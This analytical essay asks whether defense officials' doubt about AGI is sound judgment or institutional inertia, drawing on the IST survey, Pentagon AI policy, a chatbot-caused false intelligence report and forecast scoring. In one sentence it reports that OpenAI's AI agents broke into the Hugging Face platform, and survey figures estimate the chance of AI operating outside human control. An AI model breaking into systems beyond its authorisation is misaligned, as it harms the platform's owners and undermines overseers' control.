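# Defense Skepticism About AGI: Institutional Failure or Sound Judgment?

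## AGI, defense institutions and the dispute over their doubt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Leading AI companies are trying to build AGI, and some of the people working on it have urged governments to prepare for its effect on war. Many officials in security institutions (defense ministries, armed services, intelligence agencies and the staffs that direct them) are skeptical. Some think AGI is a long way off, while others expect it to change war less than its proponents predict.

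The dispute is over where that doubt comes from. It may be a careful judgment based on the evidence, given how many promised military technologies have disappointed, or it may be what large bureaucracies produce regardless of the evidence. Either way, an institution can err by acting on a danger that never comes (a false alarm), which wastes money and may provoke a rival. It can also err by failing to act on a real danger (a missed warning), and by the time that mistake is obvious, it may be too late to repair.

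### What people mean by AGI

The term AGI has had more than one meaning from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 the computer scientist Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's work, suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's definition also covered the kind of mind a system had, requiring a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control as well as the ability to learn to solve problems its makers had not foreseen.

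Recent definitions differ in ways that matter more to a defense ministry. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their score does not directly predict how many jobs a system could automate, and it excludes physical skill.

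In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, proposed a definition of AGI for US defense law. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would define AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offense, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The definition uses experts rather than educated adults as its standard, and its list of domains seems to reflect military concerns.

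A system might break into computer networks better than any human team and design weapons as well as a national laboratory, but forget everything it has learned when a session ends. It would not be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, but it might well be by Harrigan's. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2028 while expecting the same systems to exist by then.

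Even after people agree on which abilities to test, they must choose which humans to compare the machine with. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median person on all ten and still fall well short of the 99th percentile on most of them, so whoever sets the bar at the median will announce AGI sooner, possibly by years. An earlier Google DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", avoids a single threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the framework grades a system's performance from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and treats its generality as a separate dimension. Autonomy is a third dimension and isn't required to reach any given level, so a machine could rank as highly capable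 and highly general while doing nothing until a person asks.

People also conflate AGI with superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the research organization RAND, describes AGI as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence" across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which covers both. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, spoke of a race toward "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself". An official might reasonably expect a machine as good as a competent analyst within a few years and still think one that outclasses every analyst is remote. If a speaker uses one word for both machines, the official's doubt about the second will look like doubt about the first.

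The defense law Congress enacted in December 2025 orders senior Pentagon officials to plan for AGI through a steering committee but does not define the term (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US government has officially called ordinary AI "Super Intelligence", a label that some experts describe as more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

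### Four doubts that people run together

"Skepticism about AGI" covers at least four different attitudes, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

The most familiar doubt is about timing, or whether AGI will come soon. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, contrasted the claim "AGI by 2027" with surveys in which AI researchers' average date for a 50% chance of full labor automation fell in the 2100s. It argued that AGI could arrive ten years later than the boldest forecasts and still be earlier than the researchers expected, and that even a ten-year delay would change what governments should do. The surveys predate the advances of 2026, and automating all labor requires more than AGI does under most definitions. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November 2026 some experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive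 as soon as the following year. New AI results bear more directly on doubt about timing than on the other three doubts.

Someone may accept that AGI is close but deny that it would decide wars. Most wars are limited, and in them political will and the resources each side commits can count for more than a technical edge. In testimony, Mitre distinguishes two possible military effects of AGI. The first is a sudden "wonder weapon", an AGI so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defenses that a single cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind. The second is a slower shift, in which countries that adopt AGI widely gain on those that do not. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. A person can dismiss the wonder weapon as a fantasy and still expect the slower shift, so calling that person a skeptic is unclear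 without naming the effect they doubt.

Another doubt is whether the people predicting AGI can be trusted. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former engineer at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that people inside the industry think AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 150 million views. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and attributed the reaction to a fear of change that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Michael is not skeptical of AI in general. At a 2025 forum, transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, he complained that his department of three million people was "vastly under utilizing AI" and called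 spreading it his number one priority. He could also dismiss Coxon's warning and still hold any view about when AGI will arrive. Distrust of forecasters is weak evidence about their forecasts, since people who have a stake in AI or are easily excited can still be right.

The last kind of doubt is about whether to act now, which is more a judgment about costs and timing than about the technology. An official who sees only a one in ten chance of AGI arriving within five years may still want to prepare, if preparing costs much less than the loss it could prevent. Mitre argues roughly this: AGI's arrival is uncertain and hotly debated, but it is plausible and the consequences are large, so the government should plan for it. Conversely, an official who firmly believes AGI is coming may put off every purchase, expecting AGI to make it obsolete soon.

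Richard Danzig's views show how separate the four kinds of doubt can be. Danzig was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and later joined RAND's board. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said he was skeptical of the concepts of AGI and superintelligence. He described AI as "spiky", far ahead in some abilities and behind in others, and said it would not arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything else away. This is an unusually thorough doubt about timing, because he doubts that there will be a single arrival to put a date on.

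He draws none of the conclusions that usually go with it. He expects AI to change society as much as the shift from feudalism to capitalism did, perhaps in less than a decade. He also thinks AI is already having a large military effect in software, where whoever first uses it to find flaws in code can patch their own systems and plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's. He calls this advantage significant but perishable. He wants the Pentagon to move at once, saying it does not need a wake-up call about AI but needs "to get out of bed". He also wants the government much closer to the AI companies.

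Danzig also complains that officials use AGI as an excuse for waiting, which is the reverse of the usual charge. He compares this with an episode from the 1990s, when as Under Secretary of the Navy he pressed the military's Joint Staff to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some of its members preferred to wait for a vaccine that would counter all possible biological threats. Danzig had Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, tell them that no such vaccine was coming.

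Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, had more often seen the opposite failing. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal, then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% in the next 18 months. Danzig thought both complaints described the same problem. But his case for urgency rests on AI that already exists, and someone could accept all of it without setting aside money for AGI.

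### How a belief becomes money and forces

If a senior official in the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) changes their mind about AGI, that alone has very little effect. Three things have to happen before the new belief leads to equipment and trained people.

Someone must first write a requirement, a formal statement of a capability the forces need but lack. Senior officers and officials review it, and other offices with a stake in the result comment on it. The requirement then needs funding. Each service writes a spending plan covering several years, the Secretary of Defense's staff revises it, and the president sends the coming year's portion to Congress, which decides what to fund. A system with both an approved requirement and its own budget line is called a program of record. It has a manager, a schedule and a place in next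 year's plan. An experiment without that status can succeed and still end when its research money runs out.

Defense budgeting is slow even when nobody objects. If an official becomes convinced about AGI in December 2026, the budget for fiscal year 2028 is already nearly finished, because the president is due to send it to Congress in February 2027. The first budget the official could shape from the beginning is the one for fiscal year 2029, and its money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest. If Congress is late, as it often is, the government runs on stopgap funding that generally forbids new programs. Contracts, development, testing and training begin only once the money is available. The lead time runs from the decision to a response that works in the field. Officials can shorten it by moving money between accounts, asking Congress for an emergency appropriation or buying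 commercial software under faster rules, though large transfers still need the agreement of congressional committees.

AGI fits this process badly. A requirement has to describe a need precisely enough for someone to test whether a product meets it, and officials cannot do that with a term that has half a dozen meanings. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon's AI office maintain its own definitions of tiers of AGI, partly to inform "program and procurement requirements". Funding is also a problem. Collins observed that the government has usually bought one specialized system for each job, whereas a general-purpose model serves many offices, so those offices have to pool resources. Danzig added that the Army thinks in terms of land, the Navy of the sea and the Air Force of the air, and that cyber operations get too little weight in budgets and promotions because no service is devoted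 to them. He said uniformed leaders cannot move money from one service to another, so large shifts depend on determined civilians above them.

The Pentagon has been trying to speed up its adoption of new technology. Kraus describes a November 2025 strategy for fielding technology faster than adversaries do, and a section of the December defense law that creates an alternative route for testing new software. But reorganization can slow adoption, or appear to. When the department moved its central AI office into its research branch in 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected that this treated AI as a science experiment when the task was to adopt it at scale. Pentagon officials replied that the move would advance a uniform "AI-first push" without adding layers of review.

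### Two explanations of the same doubt

On one account, official caution protects defense ministries from exaggerated claims. They hear constantly that some new technology will transform war, often from people who would profit if they believed it. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a longer campaign by AI companies that benefit from this message. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* places the promise of AGI at the center of those companies' pitch to investors. Governments have also engaged in threat inflation without commercial pressure, presenting dangers as larger, nearer or more certain than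 the evidence supports. The Lawfare article cites the red scares and the domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbors, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions of AGI "all over the map" and considers the excitement around it a reason for suspicion. On this view, an institution that makes enthusiasts prove their case will reject some good ideas but avoid a larger number of expensive mistakes.

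On the other account, the same caution guarantees that defense institutions will act late. A private company that misjudges a technology can go bankrupt and a rival can take its place, but, as Danzig put it, "We're not generating alternative Navies." The existing one has to reform itself. Danzig likens a bureaucracy to an AI model because the priorities already built into its budgets and careers shape its decisions, as a model's preset numerical weights do, so those decisions don't follow from the facts alone. Its members tend to ask how a new tool could help with their existing work, such as by assisting a pilot or recognizing a target, and so they miss uses that would change the work itself. If the institution also waits for proof before it starts, its lead time begins only when the proof arrives, and by then a rival that started on weaker evidence may have its forces in the field. This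 kind of doubt comes from how the organization works, so it would persist however good or bad the forecasts were.

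## What defense officials believe about AGI and what their institutions do

Both explanations assume that defense officials doubt AGI, but hardly anyone has asked them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, knew of no earlier public data on the national security community's views on AI. They ran a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, which released the results in September 2026. The survey is probably the best evidence available, and most respondents expect AGI within ten years.

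What defense institutions do is easier to establish than what their officials believe. The Pentagon is adopting today's AI as fast as it can, but there is much less public evidence that it is planning for AGI.

### What 111 insiders expect

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and assistant secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials.

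The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. That is a stricter standard than matching skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, yet respondents' median best guess for when AI would meet it was 2032. Sixty-three percent expected AGI-like systems by that year, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said AI would never get from AGI to that level.

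Many respondents were also worried. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so few people held the median view. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and another 39% were skeptical. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050.

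One of the report's headline results is weaker than it looks. In a foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is about 34 people, or 61% of the 56 who gave concrete answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, and less than a third of everyone who took part.

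The larger problem is that IST's recruitment may have favored people who already think AI is an important policy issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Someone who regards AGI as a distraction also has little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even for the $150 IST offered. Some 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. About 45 had served in the Pentagon, or 47% of those with government experience.

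Nonresponse could change this result greatly. If all 239 people who did not complete the survey expect AGI after 2032 or never, then only about 20% of those invited expect it by 2032, compared with 63% of those who completed it. That is the extreme case, and the real figure is probably well above 20%. But the invitation list came from the networks of a think tank that works on technology and security, so even a perfect response rate would not have measured opinion across the Pentagon.

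The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. The nonprofit hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The funding, if it had any effect, more likely influenced the choice of questions, and perhaps who agreed to take part, than how the results were calculated. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so opinions may have changed since.

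So the survey can show that a sizable group of experienced officials takes AGI seriously, but not what share of officials they make up. Respondents could also name the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, and those who did agreed almost unanimously that the community underestimates the pace of progress. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI", and another, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." These answers are the most direct evidence that doubt, or at least inattention, is common among their colleagues, but they are secondhand, and specialists in any subject tend to think that everyone else neglects it.

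One respondent thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. A minority rejected AGI as a basis for policy. Some of them suspected AI companies of adjusting the definition of AGI to attract investment, and one argued that the military could improve its capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI is likely. The Pentagon's behavior in 2026 has been close to this last position.

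### In a hurry for the tools

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders and commanders a new AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy aims to give all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel direct access to leading American AI models, including on classified networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which draws on CNN reporting.

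Secretary Pete Hegseth also created a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the Pentagon's research and engineering office to clear away rules that slow adoption, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The team can waive any requirement not set by statute and take other delays straight to the deputy secretary. The barriers Hegseth listed included contracting, data sharing, approvals for software to run on military networks, and test and evaluation. He said the department now treats these as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

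Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote this line from the strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Officials who thought AI made little difference to war would have no reason to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. But the line is about fielding existing models and doesn't depend on any belief about AGI. An official who expected far more capable systems within a few years might even reach the opposite conclusion, since a mistake by a more powerful system could do more damage.

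The Pentagon has since committed money and people to AI. By May 2026 it had signed contracts with several AI companies to bring their most advanced products into the military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). That month its AI office started a 180-day pilot that places AI specialists inside operational units, as Collins (2026) reported. In June the president ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to rewrite its decade-old policy on autonomous weapons and to get the newest models to troops and intelligence analysts faster. Pentagon leaders have also directed that the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations, become a program of record.

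Emil Michael, the technology chief who dismissed the "doom loop" in September, has led much of this effort. Claims Journal reports that he thought market forces, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could limit the harms the former Anthropic engineer had warned of. He gave no date for AGI and did not say it was impossible, so his remarks show little beyond distrust of a catastrophic forecast.

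The rest of what Michael said that day was about getting more use out of AI. Earlier in the year he had helped lead talks with Anthropic over the extra safeguards it wanted on military use of its models. The talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. He wanted software that the military could use "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The dispute was over who controls a tool that both sides thought mattered, and it didn't depend on what either side believed about AGI.

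The officials driving AI adoption told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in a technology that China or another adversary might use against it. That is a reason to move quickly whether or not AGI is near. By that argument, AI that picks targets or moves supplies even a little faster would justify a good deal of spending.

### The AGI committee that Congress ordered

Planning for AGI itself has come mainly from Congress. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. A version of it became law in December as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Lawmakers removed AGI from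 the committee's name but kept it in the committee's tasks. *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (DefenseScoop) used IBM's definition of AGI because there was no official one.

On paper the committee is a serious body. The deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, leads it with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second-ranking military officer. Its members include the deputy chiefs of every armed service, the Pentagon's comptroller, and Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering. Congress asked them to write a "proactive policy" for systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. They must also assess where the technology is heading, whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, how commanders could override an AI system, and what money, staff and infrastructure the department would need.

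It is unclear how much of this has happened. Congress required a meeting at least once every three months, so a committee formed on time should have met at least twice by December 2026. There seems to be no public record of a meeting, but that is weak evidence that none took place, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce its meetings and officials have reason to keep discussions of adversaries' AI secret. In March, less than a month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth as though the committee did not yet exist, asking for a briefing on the department's plans for it. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

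Harrigan's proposed amendment of June 2026 would go further by making the Pentagon's AI office responsible for preparing the department for AGI's effects on national security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A permanent office with a budget would be more likely to do this than a committee whose members are very busy.

Better evidence is due soon. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. A detailed report with cost estimates would show that senior officers had worked through the problem, whatever they concluded. A few pages of generalities, or a missed deadline, would suggest they had not.

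Even a good report would come too late to change much in the budget for fiscal year 2028. The committee's members could influence the 2029 budget while the Pentagon assembles it during 2027. But the committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, shortly before that budget is due to go to Congress, so someone else would have to defend its recommendations.

Banks's letter also shows how little the United States knows about Chinese views of AGI. Among other things, he wanted the committee to find out how Chinese scientists and policymakers think about its opportunities and risks, and whether China's leaders hope to use AI to speed up AI research. He noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had surprised much of the American national security community the year before. China's military procurement is easier to observe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of procurement documents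 that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. That looks like the Pentagon's pattern of practical purchases, but it reveals little about what Chinese generals expect ten years from now.

### A change of name

Pentagon documents from late 2026 mention superintelligence often, but nearly all of these mentions are misleading as evidence that officials believe in it. Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the White House expected the new term to help keep the government committed to speeding up the technology against America's adversaries. She notes that the order marks no new technical milestone,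 and that changing existing AI regulations would take an act of Congress. No agency appears to have published a new legal definition for the term.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). He said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. The office also gained a logo, a web address and new social media accounts.

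The office's work did not change. It still supports Maven and a data platform, and according to the announcement, existing programs, contract solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". If officials had come to believe that machines far more capable than any human were close, one would expect a new mission, a request for money or at least a revised plan. The order came from the president and applied to every agency, so the Pentagon would have adopted the name whatever its officials thought about AGI.

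The new name could still have practical effects. Officials who hear ordinary chatbots called super intelligence every day may trust them too much, or may come to dismiss real warnings about superintelligence as more marketing. It is too early to know whether either has happened.

### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 had already shown the US military trusting AI too much. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air.

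The warning was wrong. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command took information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result in the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

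Officials looked at the report more closely only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They learned that the analyst had used AI to prepare it and that the chatbot had made a mistake, and the military called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

Accounts differ on who caught the error. Ynet and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit unnamed officials. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, but it probably confused the person who found the mistake with the person who made it, since it also describes the analyst as the chatbot's user. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions,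 and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment. The story therefore rests on four anonymous sources, though they agree on the main points.

If the account is right, the analyst made the first mistake. A specialist could have checked whether a particular item on the manifest belonged in a nuclear weapons program, but the analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's answer. The second use of AI, which put that answer in the format of a finished report, may have done more harm. If the chatbot's guess had been pasted into an email, someone might have asked where it came from, but the report looked like the documents that commanders are used to relying on. Officials found out about the AI only when they examined the report closely, so it probably carried no warning that a chatbot had produced the central claim.

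People then prepared an armed boarding of a Chinese ship because of that report. Someone eventually checked the report, which counts in the institution's favor, but only after aircraft had taken off.

For a while in this episode, nobody demanded proof, which complicates the idea that defense institutions are skeptical of AI because they require it. An organization can doubt AGI, a distant and disputed prospect, and still trust the chatbot on an analyst's screen too readily, because different people make the two judgments in different circumstances. A senior official who hears a prediction about 2030 has time to be suspicious, while an analyst in the middle of a war has a deadline and a tool that the department has been urging everyone to use.

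One case is limited evidence, since analysts misidentified cargoes before chatbots existed and nobody outside the military knows how many AI-assisted reports that spring were accurate. The error also supports a common reason for doubting AGI, which is that current models still make confident mistakes. Several IST respondents made this point and insisted that a human expert check whatever an AI system produces.

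### Who checks the tools

In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the task of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this in October, citing a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

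By then Hegseth's strategy was about a month old, and the ship episode had not yet happened. A full staff of ten might not have prevented it, since ten people cannot read every intelligence report and the analyst may have broken existing rules. But a full staff could have pressed for simple rules across the department, such as labeling any report that depends on a chatbot's reading of the evidence. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, the sort of problem a central office is meant to fix.

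Vacancies alone do not show that leaders wanted weak oversight, because federal hiring is slow and people who understand AI can earn far more elsewhere. But the same department was setting up a team to waive its own requirements, and it counted test and evaluation among the obstacles. IST's respondents wanted nearly the opposite. Many complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has to take companies' claims on trust. Officials who cannot measure what today's models do are also badly placed to judge forecasts about AGI, whether or not they are inclined to believe them.

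Outsiders have also found it harder to see who is responsible. Vincent reports that after the renaming, the AI office's website listed only two of its leaders, fewer than earlier versions had. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. An anonymous source said the program's director had left the post and several other senior jobs in the office were vacant.

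## How to tell well-founded doubt from institutional failure

Two officials might both put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5%, one after weighing the evidence and the other because everyone in the office has always doubted such predictions. An observer could not tell them apart from the estimate alone, and would need a record of their other judgments or a chance to watch how each reacts to new evidence.

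### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely will happen, and the same match holds for their 5% and 90% forecasts.

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. In the version most people use today, each forecast scores the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts:

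Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An official who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of what happens.

Suppose a defense ministry hears 100 claims that some new technology will transform war within ten years, and ten turn out to be true. Three of its offices judge the claims differently.

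| What the office says | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every claim | No, though it is only ten points off | 0.100 |
| 10% for every claim | Yes | 0.090 |
| 40% for 20 claims, of which 8 prove true, and 2.5% for 80 claims, of which 2 prove true | Yes | 0.0675 |

The office that says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are almost useless because they don't show which claims deserve more attention. It knows only the base rate, meaning how often claims of this kind have proved true in the past. The office that divides the claims into two groups is equally well calibrated, and it has narrowed the ministry's search to 20 claims that include eight of the ten real developments.

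*How to measure metacognition* gives the meteorologist Allan Murphy's formula for separating these qualities. The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution, which is the forecaster's ability to give different probabilities to events that differ in likelihood. In the example, the variance is 0.09 and both calibrated offices have no calibration error, so their scores differ only because of resolution, which is zero for one and 0.0225 for the other. The office that rejects everything scores only slightly worse than the one that knows the base rate. A long record of correct doubt may therefore show only that most claims were false.

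### Why AGI's arrival would not settle it

If AGI arrives in 2029, that alone won't show whether an official who gave it a 5% chance was badly mistaken or well calibrated, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) makes the same point about a general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses it. Finding out whether the general's judgment was poor requires looking at many battles.

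A single outcome still carries some information. If AGI arrived, observers should become more confident in whoever had given it a 50% chance, because its arrival would be ten times as likely under that forecast as under one of 5%. It would also prove wrong anyone who had said 0%. But it couldn't show whether the official's other 5% forecasts come true about 5% of the time.

The same study collected that kind of evidence by asking 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% throughout. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had real knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled it out.

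Officials in the survey were too ready to believe whichever statement they saw, which does not look like automatic doubt. Some, for example, estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%. Officials were also too confident when they did doubt something, since statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time.

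These were quick answers to a questionnaire, mostly about present facts, and an institution may do better after months of analysis. It may also be underconfident, as the study notes by citing an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit. Neither result is specific to AI, but they give little reason to assume that officials doubt everything by temperament, or that their estimates for AGI are well calibrated.

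### A sergeant's tornado forecasts

Forecasts can be right without being useful, as the US Army found in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in its Signal Corps, began forecasting twice a day whether tornadoes would strike in each of 18 districts, and he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how a critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases, compared with 96.6% for Finley's forecasts.

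Tornadoes had occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases. Finley issued 100 warnings, of which 28 were followed by tornadoes and 72 were false alarms, and he missed 23 tornadoes. The philosopher Charles Peirce suggested a better measure, which takes the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted (55%) and subtracts the share of cases without a tornado in which he had wrongly predicted one (2.6%). Finley scores 0.52. Someone who never predicts a tornado scores zero, however often they are right.

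### Doubt that does not respond to evidence

Doubt about AGI is an institutional failure when it does not respond to evidence, so that officials would hold it whether AI was improving quickly or had stalled. Such doubt can still turn out to be right by luck, if AGI happens to be a century away, and an institution that weighs the evidence carefully can still be wrong. Officials shouldn't change their minds at every press release, but they should when the evidence is strong enough to change a careful person's mind. Belief can fail in the same way, as when officials keep faith in a weapon that has failed its tests.

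Outsiders usually see only the verdict. How much they should learn from it depends on how often the institution would doubt a claim if it were true, compared with how often it would doubt the claim if it were false. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds after hearing the doubt = odds before × (chance of doubt if the claim is true ÷ chance of doubt if it is false)

An outsider should give the Pentagon's doubt about AGI more weight if the Pentagon doubts false claims about technology much more often than true ones. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and the Pentagon doubts it. If the Pentagon doubts 98% of false claims and 95% of true ones, the outsider's estimate should fall to 19.5% by Bayes' rule. If it doubts 90% of false claims but only 30% of true ones, the estimate should fall to 7.7%. Officials might give the same speech in both cases, so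 the outsider can't tell from the speech alone how far to lower the estimate.

Finley's forecasts show this. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of all cases but in only 0.9% of those where he predicted none, so his predictions of no tornado were informative. If a forecaster always predicts none, the chance of a tornado after that prediction stays at 1.8%.

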